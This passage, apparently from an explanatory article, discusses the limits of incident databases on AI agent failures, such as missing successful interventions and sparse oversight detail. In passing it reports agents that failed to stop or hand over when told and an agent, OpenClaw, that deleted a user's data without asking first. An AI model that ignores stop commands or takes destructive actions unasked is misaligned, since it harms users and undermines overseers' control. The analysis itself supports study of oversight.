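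The 17 high-autonomy cases in which a stop or handover failed cannot show how often stop commands fail, because nobody reports the times they work, which may number in the thousands. Comparing incidents by autonomy doesn't measure risk either. A lack of time to intervene appears in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the low-autonomy ones, which fits the idea that high-autonomy agents do more between contacts with a person. But most of the high-autonomy cases are also more recent, and journalists may cover different failures in the two groups. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common either failure is.

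The collection omits successful catches partly because a case must involve harm to qualify. If OpenClaw had asked Yue before deleting anything and she had refused, the agent would have done no harm and the case would have been left out. Errors that nobody notices are missing too. Wang and colleagues list 152 incidents in which a failure went undetected before it affected later actions or people, but someone must eventually have discovered each one.

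The records also omit most of the details needed to judge the person's part in a failure. Neither database shows how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether it had to pause for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. Investigators of the Tempe crash could tell when the operator looked away because a camera was filming her, but few reports about software agents include comparable evidence.
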